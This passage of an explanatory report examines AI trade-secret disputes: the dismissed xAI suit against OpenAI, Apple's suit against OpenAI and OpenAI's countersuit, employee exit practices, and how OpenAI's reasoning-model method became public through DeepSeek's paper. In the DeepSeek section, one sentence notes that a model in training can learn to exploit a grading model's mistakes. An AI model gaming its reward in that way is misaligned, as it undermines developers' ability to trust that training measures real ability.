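| Two employees | Kept work chats on their own devices and shared information with an unidentified third party | Any disclosure to OpenAI |
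| One employee | Tried to open an xAI document about data centres after joining OpenAI | Success in opening it |
| Two employees | Left for OpenAI | Any taking of information |

xAI's best evidence about OpenAI's own conduct was a set of messages. The same OpenAI recruiter had written to both Li and Fraiture on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. She sent Li a link to a cloud storage location, and four hours after he downloaded the source code, she wrote "nw!" xAI read this as "no way!", an excited reaction to getting the code. OpenAI said it meant "no worries" and that the link led to information about employee benefits. Lin wrote that even on xAI's reading, the message did not show that the recruiter or OpenAI had requested the files or gained access to them.

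### What makes a hiring company liable

A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case at this stage assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they make the claim plausible. Lin found that xAI had not alleged facts from which a court could reasonably infer that OpenAI had received a secret from xAI. She did not decide whether OpenAI had actually received one.

In her first dismissal, on 24 February 2026, Lin found no specific allegation that OpenAI had misappropriated a secret directly, by acquiring, disclosing or using it. xAI's files had gone to the employees' own accounts and devices, and xAI did not allege that the files had reached OpenAI's systems.

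A company can also be liable for inducement, which means encouraging or directing someone to take or reveal a secret. xAI pointed to the cluster of departures, the shared recruiter and the fact that Li and Fraiture had copied files while discussing jobs with OpenAI. Lin accepted xAI's account of the timing. But people about to change jobs may copy files on their own initiative, and the same recruiter may well handle several hires from one company. Nothing in the complaint showed that the recruiter had asked for files or that the job offers had depended on them.

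An employer may also be liable for what its employees do in the course of their work, even if its managers don't know about it. xAI could have used this rule if a former employee had put xAI's code into an OpenAI system. But the alleged copying happened before any of the former employees worked for OpenAI. Lin said that holding OpenAI responsible for the copying, with no allegation that the files were used, would expose companies to liability whenever they hired someone who had improperly taken files from an earlier job.

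Motorola had the kind of evidence that xAI lacked, since Hytera's chief executive had solicited Motorola's engineers to steal. Waymo also had more evidence than xAI, because Uber had promised to protect Levandowski against claims over past theft. In a separate suit against OpenAI, Apple alleges that the taking was organised, which is closer to what Lin found missing from xAI's case.

xAI had until 17 March to try again. It asked for a six-month pause to investigate, which OpenAI called an attempt to "bully" former employees. Lin refused, saying that xAI should have investigated before it sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

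The new complaint focused on the presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI said OpenAI wanted the secrets behind Grok 4, released in July 2025. According to ARY News' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, xAI alleged that OpenAI knew its next ChatGPT update "could not compete" on complex reasoning, and that the company was behind in reinforcement learning and other techniques Li understood.

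Lin dismissed this version on 15 June. An employer that is behind in a field has a reason to want a competitor's secrets, but also to hire people skilled in that field. She considered questions about a candidate's previous projects a routine part of hiring, and wrote that ruling otherwise could "expose employers to liability any time they inquire about a candidate's past work", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). xAI had also failed to show that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed anything confidential. Lin thought further amendment would be "futile" and dismissed the case with prejudice, according to the South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). xAI cannot file the same claims again unless an appeals court reverses her.

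The ruling protects ordinary interviews, but it doesn't make every question safe. Asking how a candidate approached unstable training runs tests skill, but an interviewer who asks for the exact settings after the candidate has called them confidential would be much easier to accuse of inducement. Many real interviews fall between these two cases, and both companies may lack a record of what the candidate revealed.

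The requirement that OpenAI know, or have reason to know, about a disclosure can also put companies that investigate their recruits at a disadvantage. Uber's investigation of Levandowski gave it knowledge that later helped Waymo, while a company that makes no inquiries may have less to explain. Wilful ignorance is still risky, because a court could conclude that the company should have known where a recruit got an improbably complete account of a rival's training recipe.

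xAI's failure can look unfair, because proof that OpenAI used its secrets would be inside OpenAI, and xAI could not demand those records until it had a plausible claim. Beck Reed Riden notes that courts have so far refused to relax the rules for AI cases. There is a good reason for this. If a few departures and a suspicious message were enough, companies could use lawsuits to examine their competitors' training code and experiment records. Judges can limit who sees such documents, but they cannot remove the risk of another leak. xAI also had another source of evidence, since Lin had let it seek information from third parties in the Li case months before she first dismissed the OpenAI suit.

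OpenAI called the suit part of a "campaign of harassment" by Musk, who had also sued it over its change from a charity and lost before a jury in May 2026. In its answer to xAI's original complaint, OpenAI argued that the claims were "frivolous, unreasonable, and brought in bad faith". The Act allows courts to award legal fees to a defendant when a claim was made in bad faith, but they rarely do. Most require proof that the claim had no reasonable basis and that the plaintiff had an improper motive. The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind Lin, reversed a fee award in 2019 because there was no evidence of such a motive, even though the claims were meritless.

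### How keeping Li out of OpenAI weakened the claim

The restraining order helped xAI protect its files but damaged its case against OpenAI. Li never started work at OpenAI, so xAI could not allege that he had used the files there. Sarah Tishler, a lawyer at Beck Reed Riden, told Belanger that this made it "very hard to argue OpenAI ever used anything he allegedly took". Her firm advises other companies to consider this conflict when deciding whom to sue first.

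The order's effect is easy to exaggerate. Li had been due to start at OpenAI on 19 August, two weeks before Lin issued the order, but had not. OpenAI might have withdrawn its offer anyway once xAI accused him publicly. The order also had no bearing on whether OpenAI had encouraged him to copy files in July or had learned secrets from his presentation, and xAI lacked evidence of either.

If xAI had let Li start work at OpenAI in the hope of catching him, it would have risked its entire source code for the chance of a stronger lawsuit, and a court might have asked why it had not acted sooner. Waymo's claim against Uber was stronger partly because Waymo had already suffered the harm xAI was trying to prevent. Levandowski had worked on Uber's sensors for months before Waymo sued.

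A criminal conviction of Li might not help xAI much either. Beck Reed Riden suggested in 2025 that a conviction could transform the OpenAI case by establishing the theft. But Lin had already assumed that the theft took place, and dismissed the case because nothing connected the theft to OpenAI. The criminal inquiry would help xAI only if it turned up evidence about OpenAI itself. Federal rules let a losing party ask to reopen a judgment because of new evidence, normally within a year.

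### The case for and against inevitable disclosure

xAI would have had an easier time blocking the moves themselves in a state that accepts inevitable disclosure, the doctrine California rejected in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock*. Its best-known use is *PepsiCo v. Redmond*, decided by the Seventh Circuit in 1995. William Redmond, a PepsiCo manager, knew its pricing and marketing plans when he accepted a similar job at Quaker, which made a competing sports drink. The court upheld an order keeping him out of the job for several months, reasoning that he could hardly make decisions at Quaker without relying on what he knew.

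The argument for applying this to AI is that the secrets employees can most easily take with them are also the hardest to protect once they leave. An engineer who knows that a former employer abandoned a training method could hardly avoid steering a new team away from it, and the former employer would probably never find out. Since methods go out of date quickly, a delay of a few months could protect much of their value, while damages awarded years later might be impossible to calculate.

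The main objection is that the doctrine restricts people who have done nothing wrong. It allows a court to bar employees from a job because they are well qualified for it, even if they took no files and never agreed not to work for a competitor. The more specialised their work, the more likely the new job is to resemble the old one. Two of the eight people in xAI's suit had only changed employers, and under a broad version of the doctrine they too might have had to defend their new jobs in court.

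The doctrine also gives judges no reliable way to separate a secret from the skill an engineer gained while learning it. Companies could threaten to sue over any move between similar teams, and a small company might drop the recruit to avoid the expense. xAI itself benefited from free movement between companies when it launched in 2023 with a founding team that included researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

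California's rule leaves some losses without a remedy, but it is the better rule for employees who took nothing. A company can still get an injunction when someone copies files. xAI got one within five days of suing Li. The doctrine California rejects would not have solved xAI's main problem, which was proving that OpenAI had already acquired or used a secret and owed damages. Courts use that doctrine to prevent future disclosure.

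California also interprets "use" fairly narrowly. In *Silvaco v. Intel* (2010), a state appeals court held that Intel had not used another company's source code by running a supplier's software built from it. Intel had only the finished program, not the source code, and the court compared it to someone who eats a pie without using the recipe. By the same reasoning, a business that only pays to use an AI model is probably not using the stolen secrets that went into training it, though the developer that trained the model with them would be.

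### Why a trained model hides its history

Suppose an engineer gives a new employer the exact settings for a round of reinforcement learning, and the employer uses them. The settings control how each training step changes the model's weights, but none of the billions of weights in the finished model records the settings. Customers see a model that is better at reasoning, but the employer could have achieved the same improvement with more computing power, better training problems or a method of its own.

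Traditional products often reveal more about whether a company used a rival's secrets. In *Autodesk v. ZWCAD*, the two companies' programs had the same unusual bugs, much like Motorola's and Hytera's radios. In *Yeiser v. Teknor Apex*, a manufacturer that had never made a compact hose released one after receiving another company's confidential designs. Patent applications can also reveal use if a company files them soon after hiring a rival's engineer and they cover the same technology. Courts let such cases go forward because the plaintiffs could point to evidence outside the defendant's files.

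Beck Reed Riden attributes part of the difficulty to AI's "black box", quoting Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Dario Amodei on how little developers understand their own models. But a company can know how it trained a model without knowing how the model produces an answer. Developers usually keep the code, settings and results of their training runs. An expert with access to those records could look for xAI's settings without understanding what every part of the finished model does.

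The expert might still struggle to measure how much the settings contributed. Ideally, the company would retrain the model without them and compare the results, but repeating a large run could cost many millions of dollars. Smaller test runs would be cheaper, but a method that helps a small model does not always help a large one. So it is easier to prove from internal records that a company used a secret than to work out how much of its profit came from that secret.

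Outsiders can detect some copied secrets more easily than others. They could probably recognise copied weights, because two copies of a model respond almost identically under the same conditions. An unusual tokeniser, which divides text into pieces for a model, can also be detectable from how a service counts those pieces. Reinforcement learning methods, which xAI emphasised in its final complaint, are among the hardest to recognise.

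### What WeRide proved from speed

*WeRide v. Huang*, a 2019 case about self-driving cars, shows how a company can support an inference that a rival used its secrets without seeing the rival's code. WeRide accused its former chief executive and Kun Huang, its former head of hardware, of taking its source code to a competitor, AllRide. Ten weeks after one of them left, AllRide publicly demonstrated advanced driving abilities. WeRide's expert said nobody could have developed those abilities independently in that time.

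AllRide had also put its radar at the front centre of the roof, as WeRide did, while most competitors put theirs on the front bumper or the rear-view mirror. The expert testified that WeRide's code would be useful only with the radar in that position. The federal court in northern California, where Lin also sits, found this evidence strong enough for a preliminary injunction. To get one, WeRide had to show that it was likely to win, but did not have to prove its case to a jury.

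The inference worked because AllRide was new, so WeRide knew roughly when it had started and could compare the available time with the work required. OpenAI, by contrast, had been developing language models for years before xAI existed. It also keeps unreleased models and unfinished research private, so an outsider cannot tell whether a sudden improvement took two months or two years. Li and Fraiture left xAI in the same summer, but a better ChatGPT that autumn would have shown very little about what they brought with them.

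xAI's own history shows another weakness of the argument. Its complaint says that OpenAI needed seven years to release its first chatbot, while xAI built perhaps the world's most advanced model in two. xAI attributes this to investment and talent. A crude test based on speed would make it look like a thief. Companies that start later can develop models faster because they have published research, openly available models, better chips and experienced recruits. Distillation can speed them up further.

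The *WeRide* approach could still work against a small AI start-up. Suppose six engineers leave a leading laboratory and release a comparable model ten weeks later. Training takes a minimum amount of computing power, so an expert could estimate from the start-up's chips how many runs it had time for. If competent teams normally need hundreds of experiments to find a stable recipe and the start-up had time for three, its success would need explaining. The engineers might answer that they knew from experience which experiments to skip. To rebut that, the laboratory would need evidence like the radar, such as an odd design choice by the start-up that served a purpose only with the laboratory's own code.

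Against a large developer, fast progress would probably be useful only as supporting evidence. A sudden improvement would be stronger evidence if the company had planned a different approach, hired an engineer with a rival's files and changed direction the next week. The plaintiff would usually need internal messages and experiment logs to show that sequence, and those records are easy to delete. In *WeRide*, the defendants had destroyed evidence, so the court imposed terminating sanctions, which decide the case against the party at fault.

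## Apple and OpenAI: a claim of organised taking, and a countersuit

The secrets in Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI concern consumer devices, not AI models, and cover subjects such as circuit boards, batteries, metal finishes and the suppliers who make them. The case matters to AI companies because it depends on whether the hiring company itself took part, the point on which xAI's suit failed. It also concerns ordinary events in an engineer's change of jobs, such as the interview, the last day and the return of the laptop. OpenAI now accuses Apple of taking secrets too, through an employee who left Apple and went back.

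Apple's *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026), filed on 10 July in the federal court for northern California, names OpenAI, its hardware unit io Products and two former Apple employees. Tang Tan worked at Apple for 24 years, later as a vice president of product design. He co-founded io in 2024 and is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer. Chang Liu, an electrical engineer, left Apple for OpenAI in January 2026. OpenAI announced in 2025 that it was buying io for about $6.5 billion, and more than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI. Apple's evidence comes from its own devices and systems, and the company concedes that it has "virtually no visibility" into what happens inside OpenAI.

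### The laptop, the network fault and the files

Apple alleges that Liu kept a work laptop when he left on 22 January and did not reply when it tried to arrange an exit interview and confirm that he had returned his devices. Within hours he allegedly told a colleague who was still at Apple, "I still have another computer". Within weeks he had allegedly also used the colleague's work computer.

Apple normally cuts off employees' access to its network storage when they leave, but around 9 February Liu allegedly found that he could still get in because of an unknown fault in the system that checks users' identities. "LOL, I found out I can access the [network storage], so funny," he wrote to the colleague. Apple says he downloaded dozens of confidential files over several weeks while developing hardware for OpenAI. They included a compilation of more than a thousand pages and a presentation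 on making and testing circuit boards. The presentation listed the test equipment and the faults each machine could diagnose.

He also allegedly sent the colleague links to Apple's files, advised her on copying files without alerting the security team, and moved their conversation to a separate messaging app. She joined OpenAI in April. Apple has since fixed the fault and says that, judging by its logs, the few other people affected did not take anything.

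### What Apple says OpenAI did

Most of the allegations about OpenAI's own conduct concern recruiting. Apple says Tan used an internal code name to ask a candidate about the plan for an unannounced product. An Apple employee allegedly began downloading files about a confidential project in the hours before another interview with Tan, who then allegedly asked about that project. Tan and his team allegedly told candidates to bring "Actual parts" for "show and tell", including batteries and circuit boards. In its instructions, OpenAI also allegedly asked candidates to provide slides, design files and prototypes, and to explain how they chose components and worked with suppliers.

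Apple alleges that OpenAI helped recruits leave without attracting attention. It says Tan and his colleagues circulated an internal Apple document, marked "Need to Know", that describes the security checks on departing staff. They allegedly advised recruits not to name their next employer, to avoid the "dreaded walk out", in which Apple removes someone immediately instead of allowing the usual two weeks of access. They also allegedly told recruits to let OpenAI know "asap" if Apple asked them to sign anything.

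The remaining allegations involve suppliers. Apple says that OpenAI or io had one of its design partners carry out a secret metal-finishing process for OpenAI, after misleading the partner into thinking Apple had agreed. Apple also alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal terms to question another supplier about specific components.

In August Apple told the court it had reason to believe that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information when they left for OpenAI. It called this "misappropriation at the organizational level", according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. The number alone does not show that OpenAI organised any taking, because 11 people are fewer than 3 percent of the former Apple staff there and some people keep old work files by accident. Evidence that OpenAI's managers had asked for the files or used them would be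 much stronger.

### How the allegations fit the legal test

Apple's complaint alleges that OpenAI acquired and used its trade secrets and induced others to take them. Judge Lin found these elements missing from xAI's suit. Apple's complaint still has some weak points.

| What Apple must show | What it alleges | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A trade secret | Board-testing methods, a metal finish, plans for unreleased products | Its five general categories cover most of its hardware business |
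| Reasonable secrecy measures | Confidentiality agreements, limited access, exit procedures | A laptop went unreturned and a fault left storage open |
| Acquisition by OpenAI | Interviewers drew out secrets, and Liu downloaded files while working there | Liu may have acted on his own account |
| Inducement | Requests for parts, prototypes and design files | Employers often ask engineers to present past work |
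| Knowledge | Tan knew Apple's code names and its restrictions on suppliers | Knowing that a subject is sensitive does not make every answer a secret |
| Use | A partner applied Apple's metal finish for OpenAI | The complaint does not name the partner or quote any message about the work |
| Harm | Lost advantage, and development costs that OpenAI avoided | Apple gives no figure, and OpenAI has yet to release a device |

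The biggest difference from xAI's case is that Tan and Liu already worked for OpenAI at the time of the alleged conduct, so OpenAI may be liable for what they did as part of their jobs. Interviewing candidates was clearly part of Tan's job. It is less clear whether Liu's downloads were part of his, because Apple says he made some of them to help his colleague prepare for her interview, and others may have had nothing to do with his duties.

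Inducement depends largely on what exactly OpenAI asked for. Asking for a slide presentation is close to asking the routine interview questions that Lin allowed. Even a request for parts could be harmless, because anyone can buy an iPhone and take out the battery, and the complaint does not say which of the requested parts came from products already on sale. Requesting a prototype, or asking about an unannounced product by its code name, is much harder to explain innocently, especially when the person asking is a former Apple vice president.

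Apple also wrote to OpenAI in February to raise its concerns, and says it never got an answer. The letter could help prove knowledge, since OpenAI could hardly say it had not been warned. The departure document is more ambiguous. Sharing it suggests that OpenAI expected Apple's checks to find something, but a cautious lawyer might also tell someone leaving a job not to sign new papers without advice.

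Apple accuses the companies of acting as an "enterprise", a term used in racketeering law, but all six of its claims are for trade secret misappropriation or breach of contract. Racketeering claims over recruitment are possible, though. Hines (2026), in *OpenAI fires back at Apple with trade secrets countersuit*, notes that a federal appeals court recently revived one against a chief executive accused of systematically poaching rivals' staff and data.

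Nobody has yet put a price on the disputed secrets. Apple says it has invested "hundreds of billions of dollars" in its hardware secrets, but that figure covers decades of work on every product it makes. OpenAI has no device sales from which a court could take profits, as a court did from Hytera, so Apple would probably have to rely on the development costs OpenAI avoided or on a royalty. Apple is asking for both, as well as exemplary damages and injunctions. Liu's contract requires arbitration for most disputes with Apple, except over preliminary injunctions, so an arbitrator may have to decide what he owes.

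### What OpenAI has agreed to and what the judge has decided

OpenAI and both men deny the allegations. When Apple sued, a spokesman said OpenAI had "no interest in other companies' trade secrets" (Tilo, *Apple sues OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft*, 2026). The defendants also say Apple relied on unauthorised monitoring of Liu's personal messages after he had left (Inquisitr, *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it*, 2026). Apple says it found the messages on its own work laptops. Both claims could be true, because a personal account left signed in on a company laptop may keep receiving messages there.

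The two sides agree on little beyond the job moves. OpenAI says 400 people have joined it from Apple, close to Apple's own count. According to AppleInsider's *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets* (2026), the judge, Edward Davila, said in October that he was "highly likely" to grant the injunction Apple wanted, and OpenAI then offered not to use the allegedly stolen information while the case continued. OpenAI also agreed to collect forensic copies of 14 employees' devices (Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*).

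A defendant can promise not to use something without conceding that it has it, so AppleInsider reads too much into OpenAI's offer when its headline treats the offer as an apparent admission that OpenAI has the secrets. In November Apple said that the court had already ordered OpenAI to stop using Apple's confidential information. Apple may have meant an order based on OpenAI's promise. Such an order would protect Apple until the trial but would not establish that OpenAI had stolen anything.

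Davila's order of 13 October gave Apple early access to some of OpenAI's records, which xAI never obtained in its own suit against OpenAI. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Discovery Order in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026), OpenAI had to hand over the forensic copies it had already made, the guides and scripts for interviewing candidates from Apple for its hardware group, and Liu's conversations with his former colleague on the messaging app. Apple could also question Liu, the former colleague and Tan under oath. The interview scripts may be the most important records, because they could show whether OpenAI told interviewers to seek confidential material or to avoid it.

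The judge refused Apple's request for all of OpenAI's research on metal finishes, power management and batteries, and left it to the normal timetable. He also postponed every request that used the phrase "Apple Originated Information", which he called "amorphous as currently defined". He wrote that OpenAI's complaint that Apple wanted to "rummage" through a competitor's files was "not entirely frivolous". Later that month he ordered OpenAI to provide more information about its recruitment practices and its employees' use of devices and tools, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026).

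Forensic experts for the two sides disagree about Liu. Apple's expert concluded that he had used a trade secret file in March 2026, and that in June he told his former colleague to have Apple-issued devices "restored". The defendants' expert found no evidence that he had used such a file with any AI platform, which is narrower than finding no evidence of any use. The defendants also say Apple does not claim that Liu or the colleague deleted or restored anything. Davila declined to choose between the experts, but he accepted that logs and other traces might be lost. The trial is due to begin on 19 July 2027.

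### OpenAI's countersuit

OpenAI filed 12 counterclaims in an 81-page document on 27 November, according to Pritchard's *OpenAI Countersues Apple Over Suppliers and a Former Engineer's iCloud* (2026). The trade secret claim concerns a man who moved from Apple to OpenAI, stayed six months and went back. OpenAI alleges that he sent more than a hundred confidential files to his personal accounts, some of them just after midnight in Singapore on 2 June, his last day. The files allegedly included detailed images of an unreleased device, manufacturing data, supplier information and standards for cosmetic finishes, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says Ex-Employee Sent Files Before Rejoining Apple* (2026).

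According to Hines, OpenAI also says he presented its plans to senior Apple staff, apparently at Apple's request. The presentation matters more to the claim than the number of files, because files in a personal account do not show that Apple has them, and Apple said in October that it had looked and could not find any. If senior managers asked for the presentation and listened to it, Apple itself would have acquired the information. OpenAI also suggests that stealing the documents "may have been his reason for joining", but files copied on his last day are weak evidence of what he intended six months earlier.

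The other counterclaims concern Apple's treatment of staff and suppliers. OpenAI says that Apple encourages employees to use personal devices and accounts for work, makes it hard to separate work material from personal material when they leave, and keeps looking at those accounts afterwards. It calls this "a trap" that lets Apple accuse almost anyone who leaves of theft. It also accuses Apple of "coercing and threatening" suppliers that work with both companies. Apple denies the counterclaims and says its own case is about deliberate theft, "not about inadvertent retention". OpenAI's argument might explain old files left in a personal account, but not repeated downloads from Apple's network weeks after someone has left.

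It was not immediately clear what damages or other remedies OpenAI wants.

### When an employee leaves

Both companies seem to have had the same problem with departing staff. Apple says a former engineer kept a laptop and a way into its network. OpenAI says it learned of the Singapore files only through a forensic investigation prompted by Apple's lawsuit, so it apparently missed them for up to four months after the man left.

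An employer can't always get a laptop back on time, so it should cancel the laptop's access on the employee's last day, returned or not, and then test that the cancellation worked. Apple's policy was to close access to network storage, but the fault left it open. A simple alert for any activity on a former employee's account would have caught this, because such an account should have none. It would not catch a former employee who borrows a current colleague's computer, as Liu allegedly did, since the activity would appear under the colleague's name.

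Personal accounts are easier to deal with before anyone resigns. If employees never keep work files in them, nobody has to search private messages and family photographs on an employee's last day. If work and personal files are already mixed, the employer and employee can review the account together, move the company's files back, sign the account out of company devices and record what they did. The employer should then stop reading the account.

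Exit interviews are useful for reminding people of their duties and asking about devices and accounts, but employers should not depend on them. Liu allegedly ignored Apple's invitation to one, and the signed statements that Google and xAI obtained were of little use to them. If an employee refuses to sign another confidentiality agreement on leaving, the one they signed on joining still applies. The employer can check recent downloads and uploads without the employee's cooperation, and can do so as soon as someone resigns, while that person still has to answer questions.

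Apple's "walk out" may also encourage the concealment Apple complains about. If employees lose access as soon as they name a competitor, they have a reason to hide where they are going and keep their access for another two weeks. An employer could instead reduce access to sensitive projects for anyone who gives notice, wherever they are going, and pay them through the notice period. The employer would lose some working time, and the policy would do nothing about files taken before the resignation.

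Before an interview, the hiring company can protect itself by telling candidates in writing not to bring parts, files or unreleased work. It can also bar interviewers who used to work for the candidate's employer from asking about projects they know are secret. For an AI company, the equivalent of a circuit board would be a notebook of training settings or a chart from an unpublished experiment.

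## OpenAI's reasoning models: how long a training secret keeps its value

The lawsuits described so far allege that someone copied files, but a training method can also lose its value if competitors work it out themselves. OpenAI's reasoning models are a well-documented example. These models write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI released the first of them, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how to build one. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method that gave similar results.

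### From a rumour to a published recipe

Reports about the work appeared in November 2023, just after OpenAI's board had dismissed and reinstated Sam Altman. Reuters's *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (Tong, Dastin and Hu, 2023) cited two unnamed people who said researchers had written to the board about a powerful discovery. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery* describes it as an algorithm named Q* that could solve grade-school maths problems it had not seen in training. Reuters had not seen the letter, and a source told The Verge that the board never received one. Many people in the field regard Q* as an early stage of the work behind o1, although OpenAI's announcement of o1 does not mention it. Competitors could learn from the reports that OpenAI was making progress on reasoning, but almost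 nothing about its methods.

The announcement revealed much more. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74 percent of the problems in the AIME, a hard American school maths competition, compared with 12 percent for its previous model, GPT-4o. OpenAI said it had trained the model's chain of thought by reinforcement learning, and that results kept improving with more training and more time to think. It did not describe the data, the rewards or the settings. It also hid the raw chain of thought from users, which kept competitors from training on it, and listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, complained that customers had to pay for this hidden text without seeing it.

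DeepSeek's paper, Guo, Yang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), contains most of what OpenAI left out. The researchers started with a language model that DeepSeek had already trained, V3, and gave it problems whose answers a program could check. For each problem the model wrote 16 answers. Each answer earned a reward, *r*, mainly for being correct, and the researchers converted it into a score relative to the other 15:

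score = (*r* − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like the correct ones and less likely to produce answers like the wrong ones, without anyone showing it how to reason. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and its answers grew longer as it began to check its own work and try other approaches.

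The paper also includes lessons that researchers usually learn from failed runs. The limit on how far a single training step can change the model hurts performance if it is too low and may make training unstable if it is too high. The researchers also avoided using a second AI model to grade the reasoning problems, because the model in training can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes.

| What OpenAI knew | When outsiders could learn it |
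|---|---|
| It had a system with promising results in maths | November 2023, from press reports |
| Reinforcement learning on chains of thought works, and more computing power improves it | September 2024, from the o1 announcement |
| A complete method for getting such results | January 2025, from DeepSeek's version |
| The exact recipe for o1 | Not published |

OpenAI therefore stayed ahead for at least ten months after the press reports, but for only about four months after it released a product. Any part of OpenAI's method that matches DeepSeek's paper is no longer a trade secret, however DeepSeek arrived at it, though the details that differ may still be trade secrets.

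### How competitors caught up

DeepSeek was one of several companies that released reasoning models within months of o1, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress. There is no public evidence that any of them got OpenAI's method from an insider, and other explanations have more support.

DeepSeek could have discovered much of the method independently. Its researchers published the group-scoring technique in early 2024, months before o1 came out. Guo and colleagues credit one person with proposing the technique and two others with showing that rewarding only correct answers leads a model to develop long chains of thought. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't date the second discovery, which might have come after o1. The method is now public, and Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*,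 told Science News that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand". If other teams can get the same results from the published method, DeepSeek did not need a secret from OpenAI, though that would not prove where the idea came from.

Public hints also pointed towards reasoning. OpenAI had published research on rewarding a model for each correct step in a solution, and had hired Noam Brown, a researcher known for AI systems that plan ahead in games such as poker. By mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing work on giving models more time to think, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The most useful hint was probably o1 itself, because a laboratory that knows an approach works can keep going after early failures that might otherwise have made it stop. Ho compares this to the four-minute mile, which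 other runners soon managed after one had shown it was possible. Ho also gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release, with limited public information.

Distillation is the most disputed explanation. A developer can give its model some of a stronger model's abilities by training it on the stronger model's answers, without learning how that model was made. In a February 2026 memo to a congressional committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. That month, Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts, Just Security reports.

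Those accusations came a year after DeepSeek released R1, and Anthropic's accusation is not about OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says that R1 did not learn by copying other models' answers, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. DeepSeek does acknowledge in its own paper that some of the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. But o1's hidden chain of thought would not have been on those pages, and a customer could not have copied it from the product either.

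Distillation can still save a lot of computing power. Epoch AI examined the smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent on the AIME, close to R1's 79.8, while one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9. From this and other patchy evidence, Ho guesses that distillation can cut the computing power needed for broad abilities severalfold. He doubts that it fully explains reasoning models, because a model usually also needs large-scale reinforcement learning, in which it learns from its own attempts. A company that relies on distillation would still have to build the systems for that training.

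Staff movement is the explanation with the least evidence in DeepSeek's case. Ho points out that ideas spread in both directions through job moves and gossip. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. This makes a move from OpenAI to DeepSeek less likely, although one well-informed person would be enough to pass on the secret. Staff movement is a more plausible explanation for leaks between American companies, where engineers change jobs often, but it is just as hard to prove.

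The most likely account combines DeepSeek's earlier research with the knowledge, from September 2024, that the approach worked. Distillation may have helped.

### Measuring a better method

Researchers compare training methods by how much computing power each one needs to reach the same performance. If the old method needs *C* and the new one needs *C*/*g*, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of *g*. With a gain of 2, a company can get the same result with half the computing power, or use the same amount to train a model that would have needed twice as much with the old method.

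*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated how fast such gains build up. It fitted a statistical model to more than 200 test results for language models built between 2012 and 2023, separating the effect of better methods from that of more computing power. Its estimate, the threefold yearly progress mentioned earlier, has become a common reference point. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reached the same figure from prices. It found that the cost of getting a model to a given benchmark score had fallen five- to tenfold a year, or about threefold a year for open models alone after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Dario Amodei has guessed about fourfold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

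To find out which methods produced the gains, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without well-known improvements. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but the improvements together gave only 7.9-fold, because their effects partly overlapped. The largest gain came from replacing an older architecture, the LSTM, with the transformer, and it grew with computing power. In these experiments the transformer was about six times as efficient at 10^15 arithmetic operations and 26 times at 3 × 10^16.

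Extending these trends to the largest models of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimated total progress of 3,360-fold since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. They attribute 88 percent of it, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes whose benefits depend on scale, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule for dividing computing power between model size and data. The extrapolation is very long, since their largest models had fewer than 30 million parameters. If they are right, though, the same secret is worth much more to a company with huge data centres than to a small one. At small scales, progress over the whole decade might have been only about twentyfold.

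Ho has since become less confident in his earlier estimate, which assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that the true yearly rate could be as much as nine times lower. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho nevertheless guesses that the current rate is higher, around tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that it lies between twofold and fiftyfold. The guess includes the later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, which the older studies mostly left out. He also thinks much of the progress comes from better data. That would affect security, because an employee can remember an idea for selecting data but would have to copy the data itself.

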